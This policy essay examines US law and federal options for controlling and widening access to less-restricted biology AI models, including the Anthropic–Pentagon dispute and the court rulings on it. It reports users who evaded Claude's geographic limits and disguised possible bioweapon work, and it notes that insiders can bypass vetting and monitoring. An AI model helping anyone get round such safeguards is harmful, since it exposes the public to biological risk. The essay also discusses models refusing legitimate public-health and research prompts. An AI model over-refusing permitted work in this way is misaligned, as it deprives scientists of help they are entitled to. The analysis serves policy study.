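Federal agencies can attach conditions to their grants. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, could let laboratories use grant money to pay for less-restricted models and require a biosafety plan in return. It could do much of this under its existing authority. The conditions would apply to universities that depend on federal money, but not to drug companies that fund their own research or to AI developers that take no grants.

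Grant conditions also have to relate closely to the funded work. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use a grant to control what an organization said outside the funded program. An agency could probably regulate how a grantee uses Mythos on a federally funded virus project, but it would have a weaker legal case for controlling every conversation with an AI model at the same university.

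President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, uses federal funding to restrict dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. The order ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and required agencies to suspend funding for it in the United States until a new oversight policy was ready. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

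The order regulates experiments, whatever tools scientists use to plan them. It would clearly apply if a laboratory used a model to help design a more transmissible virus and then built the virus with federal money, but it is less clear whether it would apply if the scientists only produced the design on a computer. A cautious university might therefore refuse to let its virologists apply for High-risk Use, since one bad judgment could threaten grants in unrelated departments.

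The order gave officials 90 days to revise the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders and 120 days to replace the policy on risky research. Both deadlines passed in the summer of 2025 without a replacement. A year later, the physician Céline Gounder was still asking why the government had not restricted dangerous gain-of-function work (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Until the government settles on a policy, anyone reviewing access grants has no stable federal definition of forbidden research to apply.

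Funding conditions do not reach private laboratories, so the order also called for a strategy to cover research done without federal money, including proposals for new laws where the government lacks authority. A federal access program that relied only on grant conditions would likewise miss private drug companies, which account for much of the demand for less-restricted models.

### Pathogens and weapons

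The select-agent rules apply to private laboratories. Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, must register with the government, and the people who handle them must pass federal security checks. The rules also cover some genetic material that could produce an infectious select-agent virus.

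The select agent rules do not cover knowledge, so a scientist can ask a model about anthrax without registering, and the company that runs the model needs no permission to answer. The lists name specific organisms, so a newly designed pathogen might not appear on them. Many laboratories with good reasons to use Mythos have never handled a select agent, so a program that admitted only registered laboratories would leave out most computational biologists and many vaccine developers.

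Federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to help a foreign state do so, even if nobody is infected. Prosecutors can use this law against an AI user who starts building such a weapon, but it gives developers very little guidance on how to handle an ambiguous request from someone who has done nothing illegal.

Gounder's article discusses Anthropic's September 10 report on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the work voluntarily, and Gounder objects that no legal safeguard would have stopped it otherwise. Her objection has merit because the select-agent rules would not apply to a conversation, and criminal law would usually require proof of the scientist's intent. The five cases show that a private company may be the first to notice such research, though not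 how often it happens.

### Buying access and compelling supply

The government can also buy less-restricted models. An agency that wants Mythos or GPT-Rosalind for its own scientists can negotiate the security terms, how its data is stored and which safeguards the developer will lift. This is probably the simplest legal route to wider access inside the federal laboratories, because both sides agree to it. It does not give access to universities outside the contract.

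Government purchasing has become part of a wider conflict between Anthropic and the administration. Fortune reported that the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks broke down over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. By August, Anthropic was enrolling biologists in partnership with the government. A laboratory that built a three-year project around Mythos would depend on a relationship that changed sharply within a few months.

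The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the government the power to compel supply. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. Congress defines national defense to include preparing for emergencies, and the government used the act to speed up the production of COVID-19 vaccines. An order for a model to help design countermeasures against an outbreak might qualify, but an order for a university's ordinary cancer research almost certainly would not.

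It is doubtful whether the act could force a developer to remove safeguards. Pentagon officials threatened to invoke it against Anthropic in February 2026, during the dispute over military use. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, so a company could argue that a model without safeguards is a different product from the one it sells. That argument would be weaker in biology, because Anthropic already supplies such a model to vetted users. Anthropic could reply that vetting is one of its normal terms of sale, which the rules also let a supplier insist on.

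The government can also use the act to collect information. President Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on it to require reports from companies training very large AI models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations for general models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could try to revive this requirement and ask developers how many access grants they issue and how much misuse they find. Such reports would make the programs easier to judge but would not themselves give more scientists access.

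### Bills before Congress

Several bills introduced in the 2025–2026 Congress would change parts of this law:

- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let Commerce control foreign users' remote access to technology that export law already covers. This could put restrictions on hosted models on firmer legal ground, although the bill's supporters have mostly been concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips.
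- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of the most advanced models take part in an Energy Department testing program before release. A company that released a model anyway would face fines of at least $1 million a day.
- Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board that could block federal funding for high-risk life-science research. It would affect what a grantee does with a model's advice.
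- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. An attacker with a dangerous design would then find it harder to obtain the material, whichever model produced the design.

None of the four bills would create a federal procedure for deciding which biologists may use a less-restricted model. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would control developers the most, but it addresses whether a model is safe enough to release, and a developer whose model passed could still choose who uses it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

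## The case for keeping government out of access decisions

Two groups want the government to stay out of decisions about who may use a less-restricted biology model, for nearly opposite reasons. One trusts developers to choose their own users, while the other distrusts any system that limits access to approved institutions. Both worry that officials would use influence over access to reward friends and punish critics, and the administration's 2026 dispute with Anthropic gave them a good deal of evidence.

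### Why developers might be the best judges

One argument for developer discretion is that developers probably know their models better than government officials do. In January 2026, while Anthropic was negotiating with the Defense Department over military uses of Claude, Dario Amodei told the department in an email that the company's proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the email in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits over the dispute. Amodei was writing about weapons and surveillance, but the point also applies to biology. Anthropic knows which jailbreaks have worked on Mythos and where the model tends to go wrong, and a federal official reviewing a virology project probably doesn't.

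But a company can know its model well and still be weak in biology. In a guest post that Cremieux published in June, an anonymous biologist reported several basic errors in BioMysteryBench, a bioinformatics test released by Anthropic. One question was about which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it were from mice. The biologist found these problems within an hour and admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. Anthropic doesn't use BioMysteryBench to measure biological risk, but it keeps the contents of the tests it does use private, so outside scientists can't tell whether they are any better. If developers want the final decision on access because of what they know, they should let independent biologists check that knowledge.

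Developers are also often the first to see misuse. In one case this year, Anthropic cut off researchers whose pathogen work appeared to be meant for a military research institute, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company could not tell whether anyone intended to make a weapon. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that the users had got around Claude's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic's monitoring still caught them. An intelligence agency might have known much more about the institute, so the case supports leaving the monitoring to the company and also sharing information with the government.

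A developer can lose this early view if the model runs on someone else's computers. Anthropic cannot see the Defense Department's prompts to Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. If more customers in biology store their own data and run their own monitoring, the developer's advantage will shrink there too.

A better argument is that companies can act faster than the government. A company can suspend a suspicious account without waiting for a hearing or a new regulation. Changing a general rule takes longer. Anthropic, for example, took from June to August to fix the worst of Fable 5's biology blocks. Federal agencies have been slower still and have missed deadlines on DNA orders and risky research.

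In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, which required no new law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. But a small laboratory with the same complaint would probably have waited longer for Anthropic's attention.

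The last part of the argument is that developers bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A company whose model helped someone cause an outbreak would face lawsuits and lose customers, and it might not survive. Anthropic takes this seriously. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company spends about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the prospectus for its planned share sale, published on October 26, on risks, and warns that misuse in biology could do even more harm than AI-assisted cyberattacks.

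Yet Anthropic also warns investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* put the company's possible value at $2 trillion. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. If an AI-assisted attack caused a pandemic on that scale, Anthropic's entire value could cover about a seventh of the economic damage, without accounting for the deaths. The public would bear the rest. OpenAI's contract terms also pass some of the legal cost to its customers.

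A developer's incentives can also make it too strict. If a safeguard delays a vaccine by a year, patients suffer most of the harm, while the developer loses some subscription fees. The developer also earns money from the customers it approves. It can therefore be too lax about catastrophic risks and too strict about ordinary research, even if its staff are careful and well-meaning.

Conor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks this is a reason for the government to decide. In a TIME article republished by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, he compared AI safeguards to limits on toxins in drinking water, which the public doesn't let companies set for themselves. Amodei also argues, in an essay that the biologist quotes, that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks. That view is consistent with wanting Anthropic to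 choose its own users.

The case for developer discretion is strongest for daily operations, such as suspending accounts, adjusting filters and investigating odd patterns of use. But knowing a model well doesn't qualify a company to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

### Malone's case against approved institutions

Robert Malone, a physician who did early research on mRNA and later became a prominent critic of COVID-19 vaccines, opposes the access restrictions themselves in Malone News' *The AI They Don't Want You to Have*. He asks why a model supposedly too dangerous for independent scientists, small laboratories and entrepreneurs should be safe in the hands of governments and the institutions they trust. He argues that access decisions now belong to "a small circle of corporations, federal agencies, contractors, and selected partners", and that this concentrates power without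 making anyone safer.

Much of the essay is about the government's own record with dangerous pathogens, and his claims vary a lot in quality:

- He says that federal money reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through other grantees. This is well documented. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, which passed some of the money to the institute.
- He says that strong evidence links US-supported research to the development of SARS-CoV-2. Nobody has established this. The NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to have become SARS-CoV-2, and the origin of the pandemic is still disputed.
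- He says that prosecutors charged two NIH scientists this year over the alleged smuggling of biological materials, including mpox samples. These are allegations, and even a conviction would reveal little about how well the government could vet users of an AI model.
- He suggests that American biodefense laboratories abroad are a cover for prohibited weapons work. He infers this partly from their location, for example near the border between Ukraine and Russia, which isn't evidence of what happens inside them.

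Malone is partly right about who gets shut out. OpenAI's Trusted Access program excludes people who work alone. Even Anthropic's discounted team subscriptions, which leave the biology blocks in place, are only for principal investigators or their equivalents at academic or nonprofit institutions, according to the company's *Expanding support for scientists*. But he is wrong to suggest that only governments and their partners would have access. Start-ups can apply to OpenAI, and both companies offer less-restricted models to private organizations.

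His objection is also hard to reconcile with his own assumption that advanced AI will help people build dangerous biological systems. If that is true, an AI developer that is not allowed to vet its users again has to choose between helping both the vaccine developer and the attacker or refusing both.

Until recently, developers mostly chose to block everyone. Many chatbots refused to explain which mutations made the COVID-19 virus more transmissible. James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity policy at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told TIME that this was frustrating but probably the right decision. Vetting users let the companies make exceptions. OpenAI says its trusted-access approach lets it give verified users more capable models sooner. Malone believes the models add some real danger. Someone who doesn't could still demand that developers open them to everyone.

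His complaint about independent scientists still holds. A developer could assess a person's training, project and biosafety arrangements without requiring a well-known employer. Foreign scientists have a similar problem. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TIME that it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside US institutions.

### Open science and the First Amendment

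The better argument against gated access comes from the traditions of open science. In 1985, President Reagan issued a directive that federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify work where national security required control. Under the same approach, AI developers would block a short, published list of weapons topics for all users and leave the rest of biology open to everyone, with no approved institutions.

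This would be good for science in ways that an access program isn't. Other scientists could repeat a result that depended on Mythos without applying for permission, and critics could test the model's abilities. Independent researchers would also have the same access as a large drug company. But it would fail in the cases that led to the access programs, such as the vaccine laboratory's questions about growing a virus, because the developer would have to block that advice for everyone or for nobody. A published list would work well for most of biology, but some form of vetting would still be useful for cases like the vaccine laboratory's.

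The biologist writing for Cremieux argues that because all technology can do harm, whoever wants strong regulation should have to show that a particular technology is unusually dangerous. The biologist's example is cryptography, which the US government once controlled as a munition. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing system for encryption code violated the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. By then the government was already loosening the rules. The comparison is a good warning about controls that outlive their purpose, but it is a weaker guide to biology, because encryption mainly protects information and can't be used to start an epidemic.

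The First Amendment could limit a federal access program if courts treat a model's answers as speech. Requiring federal permission to receive them might then count as a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state system for approving films before cinemas could show them to decide quickly and give applicants prompt access to a court. A federal review of High-risk Use with no deadline and no appeal would probably fall short of that standard. However, courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to rule that a chatbot's output was speech.

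The second limit applies to informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their views. If an official pressured Anthropic to reject a university because its president had criticized the administration, the university would have a strong claim. But it would first have to find out about the pressure, which would be difficult because Anthropic has not named the program's federal partner.

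Neither limit gives a scientist a right to use Mythos. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies like Anthropic. The amendment may even protect Anthropic's choice about what its model will answer. The constitutional argument therefore supports letting developers decide who gets access much more than it supports objections to every restriction on access.

Civil-liberties and libertarian groups have so far sided with Anthropic in court. FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association supported it in California with their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to do the same in Washington in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Both cases were about whether the government had unlawfully punished a company, and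 neither involved a biologist asking for access.

### The February order and the thaw

The dispute was over military use of Claude and had little to do with biology. The Defense Department had used Claude under an agreed usage policy, but in autumn 2025 it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

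At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. The government had never before publicly given a US company this designation, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

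Within days, the order reached health and science agencies that had not been part of the argument about surveillance and weapons. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude for its staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models. An Anthropic partner switched to a rival's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

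Relations soon began to improve. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the government's actions on March 26. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and briefed officials on it. The same month, Amodei had a meeting that the White House called productive and constructive, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model.

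Anthropic and the government resumed cooperation after the June export-control order, and Amodei had dinner with Trump in the autumn. On October 8, Anthropic promised more than 15 federal agencies, including the NIH, a total of $150 million in Claude access, credits and related support over three years, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape (*Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*). There is no evidence that Anthropic did this in exchange for better treatment, but a company in its position has good reasons to be generous to the agencies that can hurt it.

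### What the courts decided

In her August 27 ruling, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Its written justification was a four-page memo, produced after the two announcements, in which it complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought the attempts to keep negotiating made little sense if officials really feared sabotage.

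On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result on a separate designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The judges upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not a US company openly building safety limits into its product.

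The outcomes differed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law in Lin's case requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks fits that description, whatever the company's motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

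This reading could affect biology safeguards. The majority cited times when Claude had refused tasks for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The refusals probably included the CDC's prompts, because the government's lawyers relied on those repeatedly in California. If so, a safeguard that Anthropic had adjusted for a public-health agency became part of the case for treating the company as a security risk. A developer that sells to the Defense Department now has reason to worry about every biology refusal a federal user might see.

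Some biologists could also lose access. The department prohibits its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. A university that develops vaccines under a defense contract could get access to Mythos through a program that Anthropic runs with the government, and still not be allowed to use the model on that project. The ban could spread to civilian agencies after a review by several departments. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and that the administration urged the judges on November 18 to refuse.

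### How much political leverage the government has

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so agencies that stop buying Claude can't do the company much direct harm. The main risk to the company is losing other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic after the February announcements, worried about being associated with it, and the company told the court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

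Anthropic repeated the warning to investors in October, saying that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The warning is weak evidence about what the government will do next, because companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the events behind the warning did happen, and a court has examined many of them.

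These events show officials putting pressure on a supplier. There is no public evidence that anyone has denied a biologist access for political reasons. Universities still have some cause for concern. In April 2025, the administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands about governance, hiring and admissions. That September, a federal judge ruled that the freeze was unlawful retaliation, and the administration said it would appeal. An administration that withholds research money in a dispute like that might also withhold permission to use a model.

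That is a good reason not to give officials an unexplained veto over applicants, but a weaker one for keeping the government out altogether. The administration put this pressure on Anthropic without any formal role in choosing the company's users, and it would keep its powers over procurement and exports even if Anthropic vetted every biologist alone. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would protect applicants better, whether an agency made the decision or a company made it on an agency's advice.

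The appeal would have to be very quick, because a High-risk grant reportedly lasts six months. Anthropic had expensive lawyers and a strong case, and it got a temporary order in just under four weeks, but it waited exactly six months for Lin's ruling.

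## The case for a federal program that widens access

Without federal involvement, developers alone decide how many scientists get a less-restricted model. Supporters of a federal program expect developers to give too few scientists access, because most of the benefit of medical research goes to people who never pay an AI company. They also want the people who defend against outbreaks to have strong tools before attackers do.

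### Benefits that nobody pays the developer for

An AI developer earns fees from the laboratories it approves for access. If one of those laboratories uses a model to create a vaccine, the people who avoid infection pay the developer nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a spillover, and companies tend to supply too little of anything whose benefits mostly go to others.

The vaccine laboratory described earlier would pay Anthropic about $14,400 a year for Mythos. Suppose a careful review of its High-risk project cost Anthropic $10,000 in specialists' time. If the laboratory had to reapply every six months, reviews would cost Anthropic $20,000 a year, more than the laboratory pays. A drug company with 500 scientists using the model at the same rate would pay $720,000 a year, and the same reviews would take less than 3% of that. Anthropic would therefore have a financial reason to prefer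 the drug company, even if both were equally trustworthy.

Drug development already tends to neglect areas that offer little profit. In May 2026, the World Health Organization declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. No licensed vaccine exists for that strain (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). Anthropic's head of life sciences has said that the company would do early drug research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*.

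It is less clear that AI developers neglect academic and public-health users in the same way. OpenAI sponsors some of them through Rosalind Biodefense. R&D World reports that the company is also offering 100,000 academic researchers free ChatGPT access, as part of a $250 million research-support effort through 2027. *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (Campbell, 2026) put the first intake at 10,000. Companies have selfish reasons to offer such access, since it brings them publicity, evidence that their models work, and scientists who are used to their products.

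Most of these offers cover ordinary models with the biology blocks in place, so they reveal little about who gets a less-restricted one. A commentary in the Miami Herald criticized OpenAI for publishing neither its vetting standards for Rosalind Biodefense nor a full list of approved partners. The economic argument gives good reason to expect a shortfall in access, but without figures on applications and rejections, Congress and other outsiders can't tell whether developers are turning away fifty good laboratories or five thousand.

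### Defenders before attackers

In its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI expects biological abilities to keep spreading and wants trusted partners to build strong defenses "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". A vaccine or a DNA-screening system takes a long time to build and test, so defenders who get a strong model on the same day as attackers may already be too late.

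Attackers can get some of the tools, and blocking a vaccine developer's questions to Mythos does not change that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools, and 61.5% of those high-risk tools were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) points out that as DNA synthesis gets cheaper and laboratory automation spreads, more people are gaining abilities that once belonged to state programs.

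But a head start with a model may help less than it seems. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps offense faster than defense, because the physical infrastructure that protects people can't improve at the speed of software. OpenAI concedes much of this, saying that useful progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. A model might take months off the design of a vaccine without speeding up its manufacture. Wider access makes sense as one part of a biodefense budget, but it would be a poor substitute for the rest.

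The biodefense argument also justifies access for fewer people than the spillover argument. A program that Congress justified only as biodefense would cover vaccine developers, DNA-screening firms and public-health laboratories, but would leave out most of medicine. A group studying a rare inherited disease, for example, would not qualify, although its work might benefit the public just as much.

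### Five ways to widen access

The government could pursue any of the options below, alone or in combination. Researchers have published a fairly detailed proposal for secure research environments, but they wrote it for pathogen data. The other options are largely inferences from programs and laws in related fields.

| Option | Who would act | New law needed? | What a laboratory would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
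| Peer-reviewed places | NIH or the National Science Foundation | Probably not | A place and the money to use it |
| Federal credential | Health and Commerce departments | Yes, to make developers accept it | One background check instead of several |
| Secure research environments | Energy Department or NIH | Probably not, but new money | A supervised workspace with the model inside |
| Contract terms | Agencies that buy or fund AI | Usually not | Reserved places, deadlines and written reasons |
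| Legal protection | Congress | Yes | A developer with less to fear from saying yes |

### Places awarded by peer review

NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) already use panels of scientists to rank research proposals. The agencies could negotiate a block of access grants with developers and let the panels award them to the best projects.

The case for a federal access program is an inference from how the government allocates computing power. The NAIRR Pilot, a federal program, gives researchers computing resources. In August, NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs, on the grounds that access to AI infrastructure is "highly uneven". Neither program lifts biology safeguards on AI models.

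A scientist would add a few pages to a grant application, explaining the project, its biosafety arrangements and why the public model isn't enough. If the panel approved the application, the agency would pass it to the developer, which would do its own checks and could still refuse.

An access program for a thousand laboratories like the one above would spend $14.4 million a year on Mythos. Reviewing one High-risk project at each laboratory twice a year would add $20 million, on the same assumption. *Feds commit $5B to AI-powered research for construction* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration promised $5 billion in July for AI-supported research across 15 agencies. A year of the access program would cost less than 1% of that, though heavy use of AI agents could multiply the bill for the model. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac,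 2026) reports that overall federal research funding is set to decline in 2027, so the program would still compete with laboratory work for money.

Speed is a bigger problem. An ordinary NIH-funded project can start around nine months after the application at the earliest, while a High-risk grant reportedly lasts six months. The agencies would need a standing panel that met every few weeks. They have worked quickly before. In March 2020, the White House, the Energy Department and IBM launched a consortium that gave COVID-19 researchers supercomputer time after a fast expert review.

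Peer review might also lose some of its independence. Rozen reports that the White House wants to shift research money from universities towards individual scientists and AI, which would give the administration more control over how the money is spent. The White House report behind the plan states that "Federal support for science must be politically accountable". Officials who take that view of grants would probably apply it to places in an access program too.

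Even a scientist who won a place might not be able to use it. Lavinda (2026) reports in *After the Award* that she received a 25-seat AI workspace for her research team at a US university. The university required a review even of free AI tools, so she requested one. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automated ticket. This is a single case, and the university had not refused her request.

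Lavinda also examined the public terms of ten academic access programs, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and the NAIRR Pilot. In eight or nine of them, depending on how the terms are read, it was not clear that winners could use their award without further action by the university. AI models classified the terms and often disagreed on this question, so the count is rough. NIH could address the problem with little effort. Before the panel awards a place, it could ask the university to name the person who will decide whether the winner can use it. NIH could then publish how many winners ever logged in.

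### One credential for every developer

A laboratory that wants access to both Mythos and GPT-Rosalind now has to prove the same facts to two companies. Under this option, a federal office would check each scientist's identity, employer, training and biosafety arrangements once and issue a credential that every developer accepted. Each developer would still review the project.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, recommends giving verified scientists under institutional oversight access to one category of risky content. It recommends that models refuse a more dangerous category to nearly everyone, and that restrictions on high-consequence select agents remain even for verified researchers. It adds that neighboring fields verify people by institutional affiliation, but that nobody has deployed this systematically for AI biosecurity. Using a single federal credential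 for this verification is an inference from the paper's recommendation.

NIH runs a similar program for sensitive human genetic data. A scientist applies, an official at the university signs the application, and an NIH committee decides whether the proposed use is acceptable. A credential for AI models could reuse much of this process. The health department would be the natural agency to handle the biology, with CAISI advising on the models.

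The government could probably start a voluntary credential under existing law. It would need new legislation from Congress to require developers to accept the credential, and probably also to extend the security checks for people who handle select agents to computational biologists who never touch a pathogen. The program would mainly need staff who understand both biology and security, and such people are scarce.

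The obvious danger is that a user who deserves the credential when the office issues it will misuse it later. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that insiders can bypass verification, authorization and monitoring. With a shared credential, a stolen login could open several developers' models at once. An unfair refusal would also be much more serious. Today, a laboratory that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI, but a laboratory refused the federal credential might have no alternative.

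I would therefore make the credential sufficient but not necessary.

 Developers would have to accept it, but they could still vet and admit people who lacked one.

### Secure research environments

A secure research environment is a computer system in which approved people work with sensitive material and staff check whatever leaves. Health researchers already use them for patient records. England's OpenSAFELY is one, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative runs another in the United States. Scientists send their code to the data and take away only the checked results.

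*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) calls on the government to invest in standardized environments of this kind for the most dangerous pathogen data, with strict checks on users and continuous monitoring. The paper sorts biological data into five levels and would leave the vast majority unrestricted. The top level includes data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily or cause worse disease.

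The idea of putting a less-restricted model inside such an environment is an inference from their proposal. The Energy Department's national laboratories could host it, since they have the computers and the security staff. The vaccine laboratory's growth team would log in to a workspace without ordinary internet access, question Mythos, and run open design tools such as Evo 2 on the same system. Supervisors could see how the team combined the tools, which Anthropic can't see when a scientist runs Evo 2 on a university computer. The laboratory's industrial partner might also prefer a federal system to leaving confidential data with Anthropic for 30 days.

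The environment would be better at containing data than advice. A check at the exit can stop someone from copying a million genetic sequences, but it can't stop a scientist from remembering two sentences about how to grow a virus. Reviewers could spot a worrying series of questions and suspend the user, so monitoring would provide more of the protection than the exit check.

The cost is hard to estimate. NSF's $100 million comes to $10 million for each of ten hubs, but that pays for coordination and training, while regional partners supply much of the computing. A secure system would need its own computers, protection against theft of the model, and people to check results before they leave the system. Developers would also have to agree to run their models there. If these checks took a week, many scientists would go back to the public model and accept its refusals.

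### Access terms in federal contracts

The government is already a customer of AI companies. Buntz lists a $200 million Defense Department pilot with OpenAI and deployments at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. An agency could use its next contract to ask for access for the scientists it funds, decisions on their applications within a fixed time, written reasons for any refusal, and notice before access ends. An NIH grantee would then apply under the agency's contract instead of negotiating alone.

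OpenAI has asked governments to modernize procurement, but it hasn't proposed these terms, which are inferred from other bargains. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for instance, called for institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Agencies have promoted AI but rarely used grant conditions to govern its use, according to a study of more than 40,000 federal funding notices by Bateyko and Levy, cited by Lavinda.

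Developers pay attention to federal definitions. OpenAI's biodefense plan rules out using its models for dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined by President Trump's May 2025 order or any later federal policy. A clear federal rule could therefore change what scientists may do with GPT-Rosalind without a new contract.

Agencies can negotiate access terms under ordinary purchasing law, and the developer would presumably charge for the extra work. A contract that named one version of Mythos would soon be out of date, because Anthropic released three between June and November.

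Anthropic earns little from federal contracts, so the government has less bargaining power than its size suggests. A company can refuse terms it dislikes, and the dispute over military use showed how badly such a negotiation can go. This option would work best as a modest addition to contracts both sides already want.

### Legal protection for careful developers

If an approved scientist used Mythos to cause an outbreak, victims would probably sue Anthropic. Congress could limit the liability of a developer that had vetted the user properly, monitored the account and reported suspicious behavior. This would require nothing of scientists. Developers would, in theory, approve more applicants, and OpenAI might drop the clause that makes customers pay for misuse of their accounts.

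Two precedents suggest how this could work, although neither was written for biology models and applying them to access grants is an inference. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the seller of an approved antiterrorism product can owe no more after a terrorist attack than the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security requires it to carry. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain information about the models.

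Protecting developers from liability would cost the government almost nothing at first, but it could become very expensive for the public later. If Congress capped a developer's liability at $1 billion, that would cover less than 0.01% of the estimated cost of COVID-19. Taxpayers would probably have to compensate victims for losses beyond the cap. A developer with less to lose might also treat vetting as a formality.

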